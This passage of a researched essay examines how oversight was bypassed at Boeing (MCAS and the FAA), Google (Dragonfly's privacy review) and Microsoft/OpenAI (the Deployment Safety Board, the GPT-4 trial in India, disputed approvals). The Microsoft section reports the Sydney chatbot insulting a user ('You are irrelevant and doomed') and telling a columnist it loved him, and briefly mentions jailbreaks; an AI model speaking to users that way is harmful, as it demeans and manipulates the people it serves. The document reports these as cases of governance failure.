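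If the Evaluation Group had known the facts, it could have kept MCAS in the manuals and required simulator training. At a meeting with American Airlines' pilots in November 2018, a Boeing official suggested that the procedure for an uncontrolled stabiliser was the same whatever the cause. A pilots' representative objected that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The official's point is the best argument for leaving MCAS out of the manuals, but a crew must recognise the problem before it can use the procedure, and the false sensor reading set off other alarms at the same time. Training would probably have improved the crew's chances, though nobody knows whether it would have saved the aircraft.

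The deception explains less about the second crash. By then the Evaluation Group knew about the extension and was working with Boeing on changes to MCAS. Boeing sent airlines its bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive on the procedure the next day, though neither document named MCAS. In mid-November, senior Boeing executives learned that an internal board had called the demands on the crew an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing. Boeing and the FAA still let the aircraft keep flying. The deception did matter, however, because pilots had trained under a decision that the group had based on false information.

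The courts have linked the deception to the deaths more firmly than the statement of facts does, which says only that MCAS "may have played a role" in the crashes. In October 2022 the district court held that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" the victims' families, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The Fifth Circuit appeals court went further in the background summary of *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributing the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That explanation is too simple. The accident investigations also examined the aircraft's systems, its certification and the crews' performance, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

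Under its original limits, MCAS should not have operated just after take-off. The FAA's airworthiness staff knew that Boeing had widened those limits and still certified the aircraft. An informed office can therefore miss a danger too, especially if it accepts the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. According to the families' filing, the FAA also delegated some certification work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf, which would have made the airworthiness review less independent.

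### The acquitted pilot

The Justice Department prosecuted Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot. He originally faced six charges, but only four, all for wire fraud, went to trial. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four in less than two hours. Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco* noted that he was the only individual charged with a crime over the MAX.

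Forkner's defence was that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS, and the jury apparently accepted this, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. The simulator messages support his defence for the time before 15 November 2016, but the statement of facts contradicts it after that date by describing a senior engineer confirming the change. Boeing agreed to that statement to settle its own case, but Forkner did not agree to it. The verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove wire fraud beyond reasonable doubt. It did not decide whether the Evaluation Group had received the information it needed.

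His lawyers also called him a scapegoat. They claimed that officials at Boeing and the FAA were trying to avoid blame, as Koenig (2022) reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. The victims' families likewise think that prosecutors blamed someone too junior. They say the conspiracy began in May 2013, three and a half years before the simulator session, and included other Boeing employees.

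The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in 2021 that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. It noted that others at Boeing had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the extension of MCAS. Their disclosure is evidence against a company-wide plan to hide MCAS, because such a plan would hardly have included telling part of the FAA.

But executives can create strong pressure to keep quiet without ordering anyone to deceive a regulator. Boeing had made Level B a design objective, and its managers had told the pilots not to create differences. The people who had to report bad news to the Evaluation Group therefore worked on a programme whose managers badly wanted there to be none. Boeing's engineers and the Flight Technical Team now report through the chief engineer instead of the business units, which should make it somewhat easier to report bad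 news about a product.

### The criminal case against Boeing

The government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the Evaluation Group's work. Over the next four years, it reached three different agreements with the company.

| | Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | Proposed plea, July 2024 | Non-prosecution, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | No | Yes | No |
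| Total criminal fine | $243.6 million | $487.2 million, including the earlier fine | $487.2 million, including the earlier fine |
| Payment to families | $500 million | For the court to decide | A further $444.5 million |
| Outside oversight | None; Boeing reports on itself | A monitor chosen by the government | A consultant engaged by Boeing |
| Result | Boeing breached it | The judge rejected it | The judge dismissed the charge |

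The first fine equaled what prosecutors said Boeing had gained by avoiding simulator training. If a company considered only the fine, a penalty of that size would deter it only if it were certain to be caught. With the later, doubled fine, deception would still be profitable if the chance of being caught were below one half. But Boeing's other costs were far larger. The 2021 agreement also provided $1.77 billion for airlines, and Plane & Pilot reports that the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Much of that cost arose because aircraft crashed, so a company that hides a fact and then has no accident may pay nothing.

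The government announced on 14 May 2024 that Boeing had breached the first agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, a breach that concerned its aircraft factories. According to the attachments to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing had received hundreds of reports about improper "stamping", the marks workers make to confirm that they have finished a task correctly. In April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 plant in South Carolina. Boeing relies on these records when it certifies to the FAA that an aircraft is fit to fly, so false stamps could again leave the regulator with false information. Prosecutors acknowledged that Boeing had by then introduced rules and training on how staff communicate with regulators. Boeing agreed only that the findings represented the prosecutors' views.

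Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) provided for three years' probation and a monitor whom the government would select and oversee. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024 and told both sides to resume negotiations. In May 2025 they agreed that the government would drop the charge. Boeing still admitted that the facts amounted to a crime and promised to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

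Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. O'Connor had written in 2023 that Boeing's offence "may properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", but he dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He found that the prosecutors had not acted in bad faith, and said that precedent did not let him refuse to dismiss the case merely because he disagreed with them about the public interest, as reported in McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

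Some families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026. It held that Boeing's breach had made any challenge to the 2021 agreement pointless, and that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the new agreement. It also held that victims' rights law did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused to rehear the case on 22 May, issued an amended opinion the same day, and made its decision final on 18 June.

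So no court has tried the charge against Boeing. A jury acquitted one of the pilots. In May 2026 a civil jury in Chicago awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight, but Boeing had already accepted responsibility. In Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter’s Death in Boeing Crash*, her mother, Nadia Milleron, said the trial "was not about accountability". The fullest official account of what Boeing told the Evaluation Group is still a statement the company negotiated with its prosecutors.

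### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020, shortly before Boeing signed the first agreement, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill. Several of its provisions respond directly to MCAS:

- A manufacturer seeking approval for a large airliner must give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail.
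- The manufacturer must report new information or design changes that would materially alter what it has already submitted.
- The flight manuals must describe any such system and tell the crew what to do if it fails.
- The FAA must form a mixed team to review each new airliner, including people with expertise in human factors and pilot training.
- The FAA must approve the company employees who carry out certification work on its behalf, and must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features.

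The law also provides civil penalties for companies that knowingly withhold the required information, so the FAA does not have to wait for a crash or prove a conspiracy before acting. But the manufacturer's duty is to inform the FAA as a whole, and Boeing had told part of the FAA about the extension, so disclosure alone might not have helped the Evaluation Group.

The rule on manuals would have been more useful, because it applies whichever office receives the information. Under it, Boeing could not have kept MCAS out of the manuals by persuading the training group that it was irrelevant. The mixed team should also make it less likely that one office knows about a change and another doesn't, if its training experts see design changes as they happen and not just the finished aircraft.

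## Google's censored search project for China, 2017–2018

In 2017 and 2018, Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China under the code name Dragonfly. The people who checked Google's new products for risks to users were its own employees, unlike the FAA's training evaluators in the Boeing case, who worked for the government. Google's privacy staff learned an important fact about Dragonfly from the press.

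Most of the public evidence comes from The Intercept, an American news site. Its reporter Ryan Gallagher relied on leaked documents and on current and former Google employees, nearly all of them unnamed. His main article on the reviews is *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, published on 29 November 2018.

### What Google planned to build

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, citing censorship and attempts to hack activists' email. Sundar Pichai, who became chief executive in 2015, wanted to go back and serve Chinese users. He and a few other executives began discussing a new search engine in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype in early 2017.

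Dragonfly was a smartphone app that would show no results for blacklisted phrases such as "human rights" and "student protest", and would remove links to websites that the Chinese government blocks. According to a memo by an engineer whom Google had asked to work on the project, users would have to log in, and the system would record their location, their device's address and the links they clicked, and tie each search to their phone number. The Intercept (2018) reported from the memo that Google planned to run the service with a Chinese company, which would have "unilateral access" to the data.

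Censorship would have kept information from users, and linking their searches to phone numbers could also have let the police find out who had looked for it. The memo placed the main database in Taiwan, whereas executives at a meeting in February 2017 had spoken of a partner's data centres, probably in Beijing or Shanghai. The partner would have had the records under either plan, and Chinese authorities have broad powers to demand data from companies on the mainland. Users could therefore have faced interrogation or detention over a search.

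### The reviews that Dragonfly needed

Google's legal, privacy and security teams must review every new product before launch. The privacy staff should also review any analysis of people's search queries, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*. So Dragonfly, the censored search project, needed approval for both the finished product and some of the data that engineers used to build it.

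These teams did not report to the project's managers, which gave them some independence. But both groups worked under the same chief executive, who supported the project.

### Yonatan Zunger's privacy report

In January 2017 Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked at Google for 14 years, took on the privacy review of Dragonfly. He was one of six to eight privacy and security staff on the project. Zunger says he warned the executives in charge that people in China could be detained for their searches. Four people who worked on Dragonfly, including Zunger, said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, did not think this risk was important enough to change the plan.

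The reviewers wanted to know whether hackers could break into the system, whether users would control their own data, and whether the app might lead people to accidentally reveal things about themselves. Zunger recalled that when they briefed Beaumont, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

Their report, which ran to more than a dozen pages, concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to work as part of its system of policing and surveillance. Google would find it difficult or impossible in China to contest a government demand, refuse to build a surveillance tool or tell users what was happening to their data, as it could in Europe or North America. Better engineering could not have solved this problem, because encryption that keeps out hackers is little help against a lawful order to hand over the data.

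Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders. The meeting was postponed several times and took place in late June 2017, but nobody notified Zunger or members of the security team, so they missed it. Zunger thought they had been excluded deliberately. He had already accepted a job elsewhere, and he does not know what happened to the report after he left. He said he could not have approved the project "in good conscience" as it then stood, though he hoped Google could turn it into something useful to ordinary people in China.

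The article's claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Executives shut privacy and security staff out of key meetings and tried to sideline the privacy review | Zunger and three unnamed employees |
| Beaumont wanted the review to be "pro forma" and to defer to his views | Zunger, with three sources independently confirming his account |
| Managers threatened to dismiss staff who broke the confidentiality rules | Three unnamed sources |
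| Leaders often discussed the project only in speech, and took no notes at high-level meetings, to leave less of a paper trail | Two unnamed sources |
| Beaumont kept teams on the project apart, so that they communicated only through his own team | Zunger |
| Leaving Zunger out of the June meeting was deliberate | Zunger, as his own belief |

There is fairly strong evidence about Beaumont's attitude but weaker evidence about the June meeting. A careless organiser could have left the reviewers off the invitation, but the same sources also described a wider effort to keep the reviewers out, which makes that explanation harder to believe. The lack of written notes makes the question harder to settle, and would have made it harder for anyone inside Google to check later what the executives had heard.

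### Google's reply

On the day the article appeared, Google (2018) called Dragonfly "an exploratory project" and said it had consulted many privacy and security engineers. It added that no product could launch without a full, final privacy review, that Dragonfly had never reached that stage, and that "we never short circuit the process".

Caesar Sengupta, a vice president, wrote on Twitter that there was "no sidelining of privacy and security", and praised Beaumont's integrity. He said he had worked on Dragonfly but did not mention his leading role in it, according to Gallagher's *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (2018). Heather Adkins, Google's director of security and privacy, also disagreed with the article. She had worked on security and privacy for Dragonfly and said she "saw no sidelining whatsoever", as quoted in MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China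 project, report says*.

Adkins's denial is a real reason for caution about the article, and it deserves more weight than Sengupta's because her job was to protect the reviews, while his was to get the product built. But she was describing her own experience of a project that involved about 300 people and whose teams, by Zunger's account, were kept apart. Google's statement is also compatible with much of what Zunger said. The company could have consulted many engineers and still left the people who wrote the critical report out of the meeting where they expected to present it.

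The promise of a final review resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's argument in 1956, when it defended the Fermi reactor permit by saying that the decisive safety judgement would come before operation. Dragonfly was further along than "exploratory" suggests. In July 2018 Ben Gomes, the head of search, told engineers to get it ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", and staff were preparing to launch it between January and April 2019. By then, a privacy reviewer who objected would have had to stop a nearly finished product that the chief executive wanted.

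Google's defence also does not cover earlier approvals by reviewers. According to unnamed sources in The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act Over Company’s “Unethical and Unaccountable” China Censorship Plan* (2018), privacy reviewers had approved parts of the code after project staff told them that it involved no user data. When the reviewers looked again in August 2018, they found that the system did involve user data and felt that their colleagues had purposely misled them. If this account is correct, the reviewers had relied on a false description, as the FAA's training group did with MCAS.

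Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had resigned over Dragonfly, took this complaint to the U.S. Senate in September. He quoted a reviewer who said the privacy review had been "actively subverted". Poulson had not worked on the project, so his account of the review was second-hand. But he said he could directly verify that the prototype let the Chinese partner look up a user's searches by phone number.

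At a Senate hearing that month, Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, said he was "not clear on the contours" of what Dragonfly covered. Poulson (The Intercept, 2018) took this as evasion. If Enright meant it literally, he did not know the limits of a project that engineers were preparing to launch within months.

### The search data from 265.com

To build the blacklist, Dragonfly's engineers needed to know what people in mainland China searched for. Google's own search engine was blocked there, but 265.com, a Chinese web directory Google had bought in 2008, was not. The site's search box sent queries to Baidu, China's largest search engine, apparently after Google had stored them.

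Two Google sources said engineers obtained large sets of these queries. At least one engineer also acquired a key to the site's programming interface, which lets software request data, and used it to collect searches. The engineers then ran sample queries through Google, listed the websites that came up, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check which ones China's national internet filter blocked. They compiled a list of thousands of banned websites, including Wikipedia and the BBC, and built it into the prototype so that links to those sites would be removed from the results.

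The privacy team should have reviewed this use of people's searches, but nobody had told the team about it. Its members found out from The Intercept's *Inside Google's Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018), published on 8 August. One source said they were "really pissed". They confronted the executives in charge, and after a series of discussions, Google told the engineers to stop using the data.

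The project then had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia. People there search for different things, so engineers could hardly use these queries to make results accurate for users in China. "The 265 data was integral to Dragonfly," one source told The Intercept, and losing it had "stopped progress". Managers moved several groups of engineers to work on India, Indonesia, Russia, the Middle East and Brazil. On 17 December The Intercept reported, citing two sources, that the dispute had effectively ended work on the search engine. According to MeriTalk, Google would not confirm or deny this and referred to Pichai's testimony to Congress that it had no plans to launch.

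The report about the 265.com data is better evidence of a bypass than the missed meeting, although it also relies on unnamed sources. Whether the privacy team knew about the data is a question of fact, while whether a reviewer was sidelined is open to interpretation, and Zunger and Adkins disagreed about it. Sengupta, Adkins and Google all issued their denials before the report appeared, so those denials don't address it.

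### Why the project stopped

The privacy team's objection may not have been what ended Dragonfly. By December more than 1,400 employees had signed a petition against the project, and human rights groups, senators and Vice President Mike Pence had criticized it. Google also needed Beijing's approval, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed those negotiations.

In mid-December Sengupta sent the Dragonfly staff a confidential message, which The Intercept (2019) obtained. He wrote that there were "no plans to launch", and reminded them that managers had said in July that they could not make much progress for the moment. The published text does not mention 265.com. His account puts the slowdown in July, before the leak, but Gomes was telling engineers that same month to prepare for launch. Both could be true if Google was waiting for Beijing's permission and meant to be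 ready when it came. In that case the loss of the data was one of several setbacks for the project, and perhaps not the decisive one.

Some employees doubted that work had stopped. They monitored the code and counted about 500 changes in December 2018 and more than 400 for January and February. The monthly number had ranged from about 150 to 500 since August 2017. If the January and February figure is a combined total, the rate had fallen to roughly 200 a month, which would fit some Google sources' explanation that engineers were finishing old tasks. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate committee, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly" (Fortune, 2019).

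### Secrecy from colleagues

Google often hides new products from competitors until launch, but it also hid Dragonfly from most of its own staff, apparently in large part because the project's leaders feared their reaction. One employee said of the leaders that "their biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations". Another source said managers had told the team to deflect questions from colleagues. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project before the leak.

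Managers also told Dragonfly staff not to discuss what Beaumont had said about co-founder Sergey Brin's views on China with Brin or Google's other most senior leaders. Brin had pressed for Google's withdrawal from China in 2010. According to three sources, Beaumont said that Brin now wanted to return, but two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position. Brin told employees that he had known nothing of Dragonfly until the press exposed it. Gallagher could not establish how much directors other than Brin and Pichai knew.

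Google had ordinary commercial reasons for some of the secrecy. It was competing with a powerful rival, Baidu, and was in delicate talks with the Chinese government, and a leak could have damaged both efforts. But those reasons don't explain excluding the six to eight reviewers, who already knew about the project. Like Compton in Chicago, Dragonfly's managers had grounds to expect the people they left out to object.

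Google continued to restrict information about Dragonfly after the leak. In September 2018, according to three sources, its human resources staff emailed employees ordering them to delete the engineer's memo, and hidden trackers in the emails reported when someone had opened them. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google also replaced its usual peer performance reviews for Dragonfly staff with reviews by closed committees of senior managers who already knew about the project.

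The leak restored the privacy team's influence. In 2017 Zunger had a detailed report but could not get into the meeting to present it. In 2018 his former colleagues had the facts about 265.com, and executives already facing protests inside and outside the company had to listen to them. The team's formal powers had not changed, but it could now use them because employees had risked their jobs to talk to a journalist. No company can count on such leaks as a substitute for review.

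Google never launched Dragonfly, so the harm Zunger warned about did not occur, and nobody was detained for a search made on it. The queries from 265.com came from real people, but the reports describe no case in which the engineers' use of them led to anyone being identified or arrested.

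## Microsoft, OpenAI and the Deployment Safety Board, 2022–2024

The reviewers Google kept away from Dragonfly all worked for Google, but the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint review body, set up in 2021 by Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. By the end of 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on members of the public in India, apparently without the DSB's approval.

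Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer. It supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, and it built the models into products such as its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, whose directors could still dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so on 17 November 2023, but he was back within a week. Most of what outsiders know about the Deployment Safety Board's troubles comes from people who were explaining or disputing that dismissal, so few of the sources are neutral.

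### How the DSB was supposed to work

That October, Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on "capability thresholds", and a model that reached one had to go to the DSB before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a product built on it. The review included finding out what the model could do. Staff prepared files for the DSB that recorded how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, with hostile testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product that contained the model.

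On paper, the Deployment Safety Board was a standing review body whose approval was required for deployment. Its members relied heavily on documents written by the companies' own teams, which limits what any reviewer can catch. But the companies' interests differed somewhat. Microsoft wanted to get new models into Bing, while OpenAI would share the blame if a model behaved badly in someone else's product. The joint board gave each company a place to object to the other's plans.

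Microsoft's description of the DSB leaves out the thresholds, the members, what would happen if the companies disagreed, and whether a trial on a limited number of real users counted as a "first release". Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the DSB had reviewed, but did not mention there that people in India had used the model first.

### Four episodes with similar names

Journalists often conflate four separate complaints, partly because "the board" can mean either the DSB or OpenAI's directors. Business Today (2025), for example, wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "without full board approval", which matches none of the four.

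| Episode | When | Complaint | Who was left out or misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in India | Late 2022 | Microsoft tried an early GPT-4 on Bing users without DSB approval | The DSB, and later OpenAI's directors |
| GPT-4 features | Winter 2022 | Altman said the DSB had approved three features when it had approved one | The directors |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launched it without telling the directors | The directors |
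| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman wrongly said OpenAI's lawyers had excused the model from DSB review | The DSB |

### The GPT-4 test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the Indian test public in June 2024. He told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval before it tried the new model in Bing. Microsoft at first denied to the newspaper that it had used GPT-4 in India, and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Because a company rarely withdraws a denial without good reason, the admission establishes which model Microsoft used, though not what the DSB knew.

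In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* that an employee asked the OpenAI director Tasha McCauley, as she left a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released a model there before completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned this to the directors during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". The blogger thezvi reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

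The accounts disagree on several details:

- **The model.** Farrow and Marantz call it "an early version of ChatGPT". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, calls it GPT-4, which agrees with Microsoft's later admission.
- **The start of the test.** In February 2023 Microsoft told reporters that the chatbot, code-named Sydney, used "earlier models" that it had been testing in India since late 2020. Digital Trends received a version of the statement that gave neither the country nor the year, only "more than a year ago".
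- **OpenAI's knowledge.** Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, and also that Microsoft had not disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time.

The dates can be reconciled. Microsoft's search team wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model in summer 2022. Sydney could therefore have run on older models from 2020 and switched to GPT-4 in late 2022. If so, the February statement was accurate about the chatbot's origins but misleading about the version that ran on GPT-4.

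The disagreement over what OpenAI knew is more serious because it affects who was responsible. If OpenAI's staff advised against the test, somebody there knew about it beforehand and could have taken it to the DSB. If nobody at OpenAI knew, Microsoft bypassed its partner as well as their joint board. Altman can also be fairly criticized for not telling the directors only from the date he learned of the test, and none of these accounts gives that date.

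In either case, this is the clearest bypass of the four. Microsoft had helped write the rule that the DSB should review powerful models before release, then gave users one without waiting for the review. Its best defence would be that a small trial is not a release. A company could reasonably argue that to the DSB, but it should not decide the question privately.

### What Indian users saw

On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they resembled what other users saw later. A hoax is unlikely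 because Gupta posted the replies months before there was a famous example to copy. The post does not show that this conversation ran on GPT-4.

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, eleven weeks after the complaint. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a customer in India had apparently discovered such behaviour before the launch.

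A Microsoft support representative answered Gupta's complaint, but it is harder to establish whether anyone with authority heard about it. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who drew attention to the post, thought the representative had "no idea what's going on". Kokotajlo said the DSB learned of the Indian test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. If he is right, the warning reached the proper body in time for it to act. But he was repeating what others had told him, and neither the DSB's minutes nor its messages are public.

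OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The summary does not link the warning to complaints from India, so OpenAI may have based it on its own testing.

Microsoft did review the version that it launched in February. According to Semafor, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the possible harms together. Before the limited release, testers tried to make the system misbehave in several rounds of *red teaming*, according to the company's 2023 paper. Microsoft still had to cap the number of exchanges per conversation after the launch, because very long chats could push the model into "a tone that we did not intend". If engineers had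 studied the Indian complaints, they might have imposed a cap in December, although Gupta's conversation may not have been long.

The known harm is slight, as some users received insulting or disturbing messages. According to thezvi, the episode also had a lasting effect because text about Sydney entered the training data for later models. That is plausible, but the worldwide coverage in February 2023 must have contributed far more of this text than an obscure trial did. The more important loss was the chance to learn from the trial. Releasing a chatbot to a few users first is a sensible precaution if someone collects the results and can delay the next stage. It is not known how many people took part, how many complained or who read the complaints. Madhyamam reported that the users did not know they were using GPT-4, so they could hardly have reported its faults to OpenAI.

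### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from Hagey's book, which relies on insiders. Nobody has published the DSB's decisions from that winter, so readers can't check the account against them.

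This episode concerns a false report of a review, whereas the complaint about India is that no review took place. Altman may have misunderstood what the DSB had decided or described approvals he expected soon. Either way, the directors would have had no reason to ask about the two features that had not passed. The allegation does not mean that OpenAI released those features without approval, and the DSB could still have stopped them.

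The directors were in a poor position to notice the error. Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, recalled that when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, the board had not tried the model and did not know about its jailbreaks, the prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. This is one tester's recollection, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Directors who had not used GPT-4 and relied on Altman for news of the DSB would mostly have learned of a problem when he chose to mention it.

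### ChatGPT and the directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a TED podcast interview in May 2024 that the directors had received no notice and learned about it on Twitter. At a conference a few days later, Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events, but he did not specifically address the launch. Bret Taylor, by then the chair of OpenAI's board, pointed to the outside review that had followed Altman's dismissal.

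The ChatGPT launch is the weakest of the four examples of bypass. ChatGPT used a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI already offered to software developers, and the company presented it as a research preview. Few people expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. The directors' job was to oversee Altman and the nonprofit's mission. There is no sign that they had a defined duty to examine each product before launch, so telling them about ChatGPT would not necessarily have produced a safety review. Toner's complaint is still a serious one about governance. McCauley later testified that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and they have not done so if a director learns about a major launch from social media.

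### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most direct evidence about it. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, she said Altman had incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Hagey had reported the same dispute in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey wrote that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice.

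Murati testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, so her evidence is better than most of the evidence on the other episodes. Altman could still have made an honest mistake. The DSB's review depended on capability thresholds, and a lawyer could have said something general about updates to approved models that Altman took as permission. Even then, as with Boeing's MCAS, the review body should have decided whether the change fell within its remit.

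Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further in court, alleging that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati's reported evidence supports only the allegation about the false statement. Because she checked, the DSB may have reviewed the model after all. A press report reposted by Sarkari Forms confuses McCauley's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo with the Indian launch, which happened about a year earlier and involved a different model.

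Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Assuming Molo's facts were true, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case, but his reasoning holds regardless of the fee. If a chief executive can decide alone that a model needs no review, the board has no way of knowing which unreviewed models are safe.

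No known harm came from GPT-4 Turbo's release, but this is weak evidence about the risk, because the model closely resembled one that millions of people were already using.

### The law firm's review

After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his dismissal, under the supervision of two new directors, Taylor and Larry Summers. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous directors. The firm concluded that those directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him, and that concerns about product safety or security had not caused their decision.

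This last finding doesn't contradict Toner or McCauley, because directors could have doubted Altman's candour about the DSB without believing that GPT-4 was dangerous. The finding also doesn't clear up any of the four episodes.

OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Farrow and Marantz reported that the law firm delivered its findings orally and produced no written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefings, but a person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary, and thezvi called the whole exercise "mostly fake". Nobody can properly test that judgement without the lawyers' findings, but the lack of a written report is a serious defect in itself, because anyone who was not briefed has only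 OpenAI's summary to go on.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and several former insiders testified under oath for the first time. Musk also owned a rival AI company, and his lawyers had a strong incentive to present Altman's conduct in the worst light.

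In a video deposition, McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Former directors testified that they had removed him over concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and McCauley had both voted for the dismissal, so they were also defending their own decision.

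Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products during her time there. At the end of 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very capable AI, and she then left. The Piedmont Exedra reports that OpenAI also disbanded its "superalignment" safety team then, but Fortune (2024) had already reported the end of that team in May. Campbell's testimony makes it more plausible that safety reviews were losing influence, but it can't show whether any particular model skipped one.

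Altman answered the charge of dishonesty in general terms. Quartz (2026) reported that when asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so," according to World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk*.

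On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took about two hours to find that he had sued after the three-year time limit expired. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict the same day. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that, because the claims were out of time, the jurors never considered whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its duties. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading for an appeal with its core claims untested.

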